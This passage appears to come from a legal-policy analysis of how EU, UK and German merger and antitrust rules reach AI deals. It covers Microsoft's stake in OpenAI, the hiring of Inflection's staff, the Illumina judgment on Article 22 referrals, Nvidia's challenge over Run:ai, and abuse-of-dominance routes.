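OpenAI restructured in October 2025, and its business is now run by a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose and ordinary shares. Microsoft (2025) put its holding at roughly 27 per cent, worth about $135 billion, if all convertible interests count as shares. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power, and OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

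A 27 per cent stake looks more like a conventional minority investment than the old profit rights did, and it could in principle give *de facto* control. If every share carried one vote, Microsoft would have a simple majority whenever the shareholders present held less than 54 per cent of the votes. Turnout that low is unlikely in a company with a few very large owners. According to Digital Policy Alert, a 2026 EU merger notification also describes OpenAI's operating company as controlled by the non-profit OpenAI Foundation.

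Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their ties again in 2026. Microsoft announced that its licence would run to 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products on any cloud. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue will continue through 2030, now subject to a cap. *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026), an article from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, dates the change to April, two months after Amazon said that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Amazon, OpenAI's largest new backer, is one of Microsoft's main rivals in cloud computing. By the end of June Microsoft had paid $11.9 billion of the $13 billion it had promised OpenAI.

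Microsoft now also depends on OpenAI. Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the quarter to 30 September 2026, about 11 per cent of the total. That would make a threat by Microsoft to cut OpenAI off even less credible than in 2023.

Unlike Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI, OpenAI's new joint venture with SoftBank went through EU merger control. SB OAI Japan sells AI services to Japanese businesses, and Jiji Press' *SoftBank Launches New Joint Venture with OpenAI* (2025) describes it as equally owned by OpenAI and a SoftBank company. Joint control was therefore easy to establish, and the parties declared it when they notified the venture in April 2026. The Commission approved the venture on 4 May, according to Digital Policy Alert. The difference in treatment follows from a test based on control and the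 parents' turnover, but it is strange if the aim is to examine the deals that matter most to European consumers.

### Should merger law reach minority stakes?

Vaithyanathan points out that lowering the threshold would let authorities step in while a lab is still becoming dependent on one supplier's infrastructure. They could also examine whether a cloud company learns too much about a lab's plans from the lab's bills and board papers. In 2014, the Commission suggested a limited system for reviewing minority stakes but never turned it into legislation.

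As Vaithyanathan concedes, a test broad enough to catch this kind of influence will also catch ordinary investments. AI labs need a great deal of capital, and many of the companies that can provide it also sell them chips or computing power. The British experience is also discouraging. The law firm Weil notes that the CMA spent 15 months on Microsoft and OpenAI before finding it had no jurisdiction, and that the UK government was planning to curb the CMA's unusually broad merger powers.

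Still, the UK's lower threshold was clear enough to apply, and Microsoft conceded that it had material influence over OpenAI. The CMA had no case because Microsoft had gained that influence in 2019, before OpenAI was widely seen as important. A European version would have the same problem unless later deals could trigger a new review, such as an investor doubling its stake or signing an exclusive supply contract. That would close the gap, but it would also mean repeated reviews and leave young companies facing uncertainty between funding rounds.

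### Antitrust law and the exclusivity clauses

The Commission doesn't need to prove control to act against an exclusivity clause. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, unless their benefits are large enough and consumers share in them. Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. Neither has a turnover threshold like the one for mergers.

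An exclusive supply contract with Microsoft would require OpenAI to refuse computing power from a rival cloud company even at a lower price, so the rival couldn't win one of the biggest customers in the market. If OpenAI also had to sell its models only through Microsoft's cloud, the rival couldn't offer them to its own customers either. To intervene under Article 101, the Commission would normally have to show that such terms harm competition in the market as a whole, and then consider whether Microsoft needed exclusivity to justify its investment. Under Article 102, it would first have to show that Microsoft was dominant.

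In March 2024 the Commission sent antitrust questions to several large technology companies, including Microsoft. In her June speech, Vestager announced follow-up questions about whether "certain exclusivity clauses" between Microsoft and OpenAI could harm competitors. Fortune reported that these went to Microsoft's rivals. It isn't clear what became of the answers, and there is no public sign that the Commission opened a formal case over the clauses. The companies have since dropped the main ones themselves, so a case now would mostly concern past conduct.

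Antitrust enforcement can also be faster than its reputation suggests. In June 2026, according to Vaithyanathan, the Commission ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to WhatsApp's business tools while its investigation continued. But the Commission could act because Meta had already changed its terms and shut rivals out, whereas an investor that builds influence over a lab may never do anything so visible. Even if the Commission had struck down the exclusivity clauses in 2024, Microsoft would have kept its claim on OpenAI's profits, its access to the technology and its regular contact with OpenAI's managers.

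## Microsoft–Inflection: hiring a lab's staff and the limits of the turnover thresholds

Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection in March 2022 to make AI products for consumers. Its main product was Pi, a chatbot focused on emotional intelligence. On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman, Simonyan and several of their colleagues. Suleyman became chief executive of Microsoft AI and Simonyan its chief scientist.

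The fullest public account of the deal is the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024). The CMA understood that Microsoft had hired almost the whole team. Microsoft also signed four agreements with Inflection:

- Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology.
- It paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring.
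- It increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and removed restrictions on how Inflection could use it.
- It lent Inflection some of its former engineers for technical support during a transition period.

The CMA removed the prices from its published decision, but The Logic, a Canadian business outlet, gives a reported total of $650 million.

Microsoft had already invested in Inflection, but it bought no shares in this deal. It told the CMA that it didn't want the whole company, because it had its own chatbot, Copilot, and no use for Pi's users or trademark. The CMA thought Microsoft's internal documents only partly supported this. Haekens (2026) notes in *Reverse Acquihires in AI* that Inflection still exists and now mainly licenses its technology to other companies.

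### How hiring people can be a concentration

Buying assets can be a concentration even without a sale of shares. Under the Commission's Consolidated Jurisdictional Notice, the assets must amount to a business with a market presence, to which turnover can be clearly attributed. A licence without other assets normally qualifies only if it is exclusive.

Microsoft's licence wasn't exclusive, and companies often hire engineers from their rivals, but the Commission looked at the arrangements together and thought Inflection's market position had moved to Microsoft. Microsoft had the people who built Inflection's models and the right to use what they had built, so it could carry on Inflection's work, which Inflection would have struggled to do without those people.

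Microsoft told the Commission about the deal but denied that it was a concentration, according to Bird & Bird. It also argued that recruiting talent fosters competition (Eulerpool, *Microsoft acquires AI startup Personal*). ITIF (2024) made a similar case to the CMA, pointing out that the two firms still had separate management and developed their own products.

ITIF doesn't really answer the Commission's argument, because Inflection could remain an independent company after its main business had moved elsewhere, just as a restaurant owner can sell the restaurant and keep the company that used to run it.

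A better objection is that an employer doesn't control its staff the way it controls a factory. Suleyman's team could have resigned a month later, and a concentration has to be lasting. But a buyer of all the shares in an AI lab runs the same risk, and nobody doubts that that purchase is a concentration.

It's harder to say how many people a company can hire before the hiring becomes a concentration. Hiring almost all of Inflection's team and obtaining a licence was enough, but hiring half the team without a licence might not be, even if that half included everyone who knew how to train the models. According to PYMNTS, Olivier Guersent, who headed the Commission's competition department until 2025, argued that merger assessments should treat a workforce as an asset rather than a series of individual hires, which makes sense but doesn't establish how many hires would amount to a concentration.

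The uncertainty matters because these deals have become common. By the time of The Logic's report, Microsoft, Google and Amazon had made four such deals in 2024. Vestager had said after the Inflection deal that the Commission could act if such hiring became a trend and companies seemed to be using it to get around merger law.

### Article 22 and the Illumina judgment

Although Inflection's turnover was too low to require notification anywhere in the EU, seven member states asked the Commission to review the deal under Article 22. They withdrew their requests after the Court of Justice ruled in *Illumina* on 3 September 2024. Later that month the Commission announced it would not examine the deal, as Silicon UK's *Microsoft's Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds* (2024) reports.

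EU governments wrote Article 22 in 1989, mainly for countries such as the Netherlands that had no merger law. In 1997 they extended it so that several countries could refer a deal together, which spared companies parallel reviews. As more countries adopted merger laws, the Commission discouraged referrals from authorities that couldn't review the deal themselves.

The Commission reversed this policy in March 2021. It was worried about killer acquisitions, particularly in the technology and drug industries, and invited national authorities to refer deals below their own thresholds. According to Lexxion's *The modernisation of EU merger control*, the Commission had discussed the new approach with those authorities beforehand, in a working group and in writing.

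Illumina's purchase of Grail was the first test. The French competition authority asked the Commission to review the deal, and the Commission agreed on 19 April 2021. Six national authorities made or joined the request, and none could have examined the deal under its own merger rules, according to Macfarlanes' *Illumina/Grail*.

The EU's General Court upheld the policy in July 2022. Article 22 lets a member state refer "any concentration" that affects trade between member states and threatens to significantly affect competition on its territory. The court found that this wording does not require the referring authority to have jurisdiction of its own, and that the article's history, context and purpose support the same reading. The Commission then blocked the deal and fined Illumina for completing it without clearance.

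The Court of Justice considered the same four things and disagreed on each, as McDermott Will & Emery's *Illumina/GRAIL* (2024) explains. The words "any concentration" didn't settle the question by themselves. Legislators wrote Article 22 to help countries without merger laws and to spare companies multiple filings, not to catch deals that national thresholds left out. The Regulation also has a procedure for changing the EU thresholds, so if they miss important deals, it is for legislators to change them.

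The Court also relied on legal certainty, saying that companies "must be able easily to determine" whether they need a review, which authority will carry it out and when it will decide (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Illumina Grail*). Under the 2021 policy, a start-up with no European revenue would have had to consider whether any of 27 member states might take an interest in its sale. Competition scholar Anna Tzanaki warns in *Illumina's Light on Article 22 EUMR* that the exception could have overridden the rule.

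A country that sets merger thresholds has decided that its authority shouldn't examine smaller deals. If the authority could refer those deals to the Commission anyway, it would be handing over a power that its legislators had chosen not to give it. This is why a country with a merger law can't refer a deal below its thresholds, even though a country with no merger law can refer a small deal.

The judgment therefore annulled the Commission's decisions to review Illumina's purchase of Grail, on which the later ban and fine were based. It also removed the basis for other requests, and Taylor Wessing's *The uncertain future of EU and Dutch merger control* (2024) reports that member states withdrew every pending referral that relied on the Commission's reading.

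### Ibáñez Colomo and the question of where merger control is going

*EU merger control quo vadis?* (De Stefano and Ibáñez Colomo, 2024) is a two-page editorial in the *Journal of European Competition Law & Practice*, which accepted it on 26 September 2024, about three weeks after the judgment. Ibáñez Colomo doesn't seem to have written about Article 22 on his blog.

His wider argument about legal limits supports the judgment, though this is an inference. The Court decided for itself what Article 22 means. It also told the Commission, in effect, to ask legislators for the power it wanted instead of finding it in an old text.

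The judgment doesn't test Ibáñez Colomo's forecast that judges will defer to the Commission, because the Court could interpret Article 22 without analysing any market.

### The UK review and the German one

The CMA decided its own case on 4 September 2024, one day after the *Illumina* judgment. It found that the deal was a merger and cleared it.

UK merger law applies when two "enterprises" cease to be distinct. An enterprise can be part of a business's activities rather than a whole company, and the CMA asks whether what the buyer acquired allows those activities to continue. AI models go out of date quickly, so the CMA treated the developers as the core of the business. Microsoft had acquired the developers and the technology they needed to continue Inflection's plans for consumer products. The CMA added that hiring a team with the relevant know-how might be enough even without other assets.

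The CMA could also review the deal despite Inflection's low sales, because UK law offers an alternative to the turnover test. Under the share of supply test, the CMA has jurisdiction if the merging firms together supply at least 25 per cent of some product in the UK and the merger increases their share, even by a very small amount. The CMA measured shares by visits to chatbot websites in February 2024 and found a combined share above 25 per cent, including between 0 and 5 percentage points from Inflection.

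To get there, the CMA counted ChatGPT as part of Microsoft's share, because Microsoft has material influence over OpenAI. Microsoft's investment in one lab therefore helped bring its hiring from another under review. This is a sensible way to look at market power, but it would have been hard to predict that the CMA would measure shares by website visits and attribute a partner's product to Microsoft.

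The question of harm to competition was straightforward. Pi performed about as well as many other chatbots on general tests, but it had a tiny share of UK visits and hadn't sustained its user growth. Competitors didn't see its emotional intelligence as much of a threat, and could have copied its features if customers had come to value them. Inflection had also begun to offer models to businesses, but none of the potential customers who had considered them named a feature that made them more attractive than established rivals' models.

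Germany's Federal Cartel Office also concluded that the deal was a concentration, but it had no jurisdiction. Besides its ordinary turnover thresholds, Germany has a price threshold, which covers deals worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations in the country. The reported price of $650 million, roughly €600 million at the time, was high enough, but Inflection didn't have substantial operations in Germany because too few people there used Pi. The Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Microsoft/Inflection* (2025) supports a proposal to consider German users whom a company is very likely to gain later.

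All three authorities therefore thought that Microsoft had acquired a business, but only the British one could review the purchase. The CMA assessed competition in chatbots and AI models worldwide, so the Commission would probably have cleared the deal too. Losing jurisdiction over Inflection seems to have done European consumers little harm. But the same rules would also have exempted from review the purchase of a lab with equally low sales and much better technology.

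### Call-in powers and Nvidia's challenge

On the day of the *Illumina* judgment, the Commission said it could still review small deals referred by countries whose own law lets them call in deals below their thresholds. Authorities in those countries have jurisdiction under national law, which the Court had said was missing.

Italy soon used its power on Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software helps customers share AI chips between tasks. The Commission noted in a statement carried by EU Reporter that Run:ai had negligible revenue. Italian law lets the competition authority demand notification of a deal that may pose concrete risks to competition and meets certain other conditions. The authority demanded notification of the Run:ai purchase and then referred the case to the Commission, which cleared it in December 2024.

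Nvidia still applied to the General Court, where it argues that the Commission misread Article 22 and breached the *Illumina* judgment, according to an official notice on EUR-Lex summarising the application. It describes Italy's call-in power as loosely defined and discretionary, and objects that the authority can use it after the event. At a hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia hadn't challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce, 2026, *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*). There is no sign of a judgment yet.

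Both the Commission and Nvidia can rely on *Illumina*. The ruling itself supports the Commission more strongly, since it was about authorities that can't review a deal under national law. Nvidia has a good argument from the Court's reasons, because a company can't "easily determine" whether it needs a review if that depends on whether the Italian authority later sees a risk. But the judges' question to Nvidia suggests a possible answer, that any fault lies in the Italian law or how the authority used it, and Italian courts should deal with that first.

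The outcome will affect much of Europe. Nine EU countries have call-in powers and another 12 are due to get them in the coming years, according to Geoffrey Gray of Ireland's competition authority, quoted in Boyce (2026), *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*. If Nvidia wins, countries could still use these powers to review deals themselves but might not be able to refer them to the European Commission. Several authorities could then examine the same deal at different times, which would be worse for companies than a single review by the Commission.

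Gray also defends call-in powers as good for business, because countries have introduced them while raising their ordinary thresholds. Ireland reviewed about 100 mergers in 2025 and expected its new thresholds to remove about half of such cases. Gray adds that, apart from Italy, nearly every country with the power has used it on only one merger. The burden on companies so far has therefore been mostly uncertainty about whether an authority will call in a deal, since authorities have rarely done so.

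Even a call-in power might not have been enough in Microsoft's case. Under a test like Italy's, an authority would have needed to identify a concrete risk to competition, and Pi's weak position would have made that difficult.

### The duty to inform, and abuse of dominance

National authorities can't call in a deal they don't know about. Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act, the EU's rulebook for large online platforms, partly solves this problem. It requires "gatekeepers", platform companies designated by the Commission under the Act, to tell the Commission about planned concentrations involving digital services, even those below every turnover threshold (Šmejkal 2023, *Dynamic industries require a dynamic approach to law?*). The Commission passes the information to member states, which can use it to request a referral.

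Microsoft is a gatekeeper, and it notified the Commission of the Inflection deal under Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act. But Article 14 doesn't give anyone the power to review or stop the deal. It applies only to concentrations, so a gatekeeper that sincerely regards a mass hiring as ordinary recruitment may think it has nothing to report. It also covers only gatekeepers, and Nvidia wasn't one when it bought Run:ai.

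Competition authorities can also treat an acquisition as an abuse of dominance under Article 102. The Court of Justice confirmed this in *Towercast* in March 2023. TDF, a French broadcasting infrastructure company, had bought a smaller competitor in a deal too small for merger review, and a rival complained. The Court held that the Merger Regulation doesn't prevent a national authority from examining such a deal later. BCLP's *Doing a deal as an abuse of dominance* explains that ordinary legislation can't override Article 102 because it is part of the EU treaties.

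Less than a week after the judgment, Belgium's competition authority relied on it to open an investigation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Towercast* (2023). The Kluwer article suggests that this route could become important for acqui-hires. One clear advantage is that Article 102 can apply whether or not the hiring counts as a concentration.

Article 102 applies to an acquisition only if the buyer is already dominant, and the authority must show that the purchase substantially impedes competition. A small increase in a dominant firm's size isn't enough. In *Towercast*, the Court described a market in which the only firms left are those whose behaviour depends on the dominant one. Microsoft's hiring of a team with few users and many competitors falls far short of that. Article 102 is more promising against a firm that dominates its market and hires away the staff of its only serious challenger.

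It's also a poor substitute for merger control. The companies may have combined their staff and technology long before a case begins, and no court can order engineers to return to their old employer. A deal can also remain open to challenge after the companies complete it. The Court refused TDF's request to apply its ruling only to future deals. In Eyes on Europe's *Interview with Jean-François Bellis on the 20 years of EU Merger Guidelines* (2026), Bellis, a veteran competition lawyer, lists the legal uncertainty after *Towercast* and *Illumina* among the four most important issues in merger reform.

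### Reach and legal certainty in late 2026

The Commission can currently review a small AI deal only if a member state has jurisdiction over it and refers it. National authorities can also bring abuse cases after completion. The new merger guidelines do not change the thresholds.

Under these routes, a company that buys a start-up with almost no revenue must consider a growing number of national call-in powers, each with its own conditions, and an unusually harmful deal may still escape review if no authority picks it up in time. The case for accepting this uncertainty is that turnover is a poor measure of a young AI lab's importance.

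A threshold based on deal price would probably be a better compromise. The buyer knows the price before it signs, and a company that pays hundreds of millions for a lab with few sales presumably expects it to become valuable. Legislators would have to adopt such a threshold, which is consistent with the *Illumina* judgment and, by inference, with Ibáñez Colomo's view of who should expand the Commission's powers.

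The German case shows that the details of a price threshold would be difficult to work out. The threshold would need to require some link to Europe, or the Commission would have to review large deals with no effect there, but Germany's version of that requirement excluded Inflection. Acqui-hires would also make the price harder to calculate. Microsoft spread its money over a licence, a waiver of legal claims and a line of credit, on top of what it paid the staff. The CMA included the credit in the cost of the deal, but a company close to the threshold would have good reason to argue that a loan isn't part of the price.
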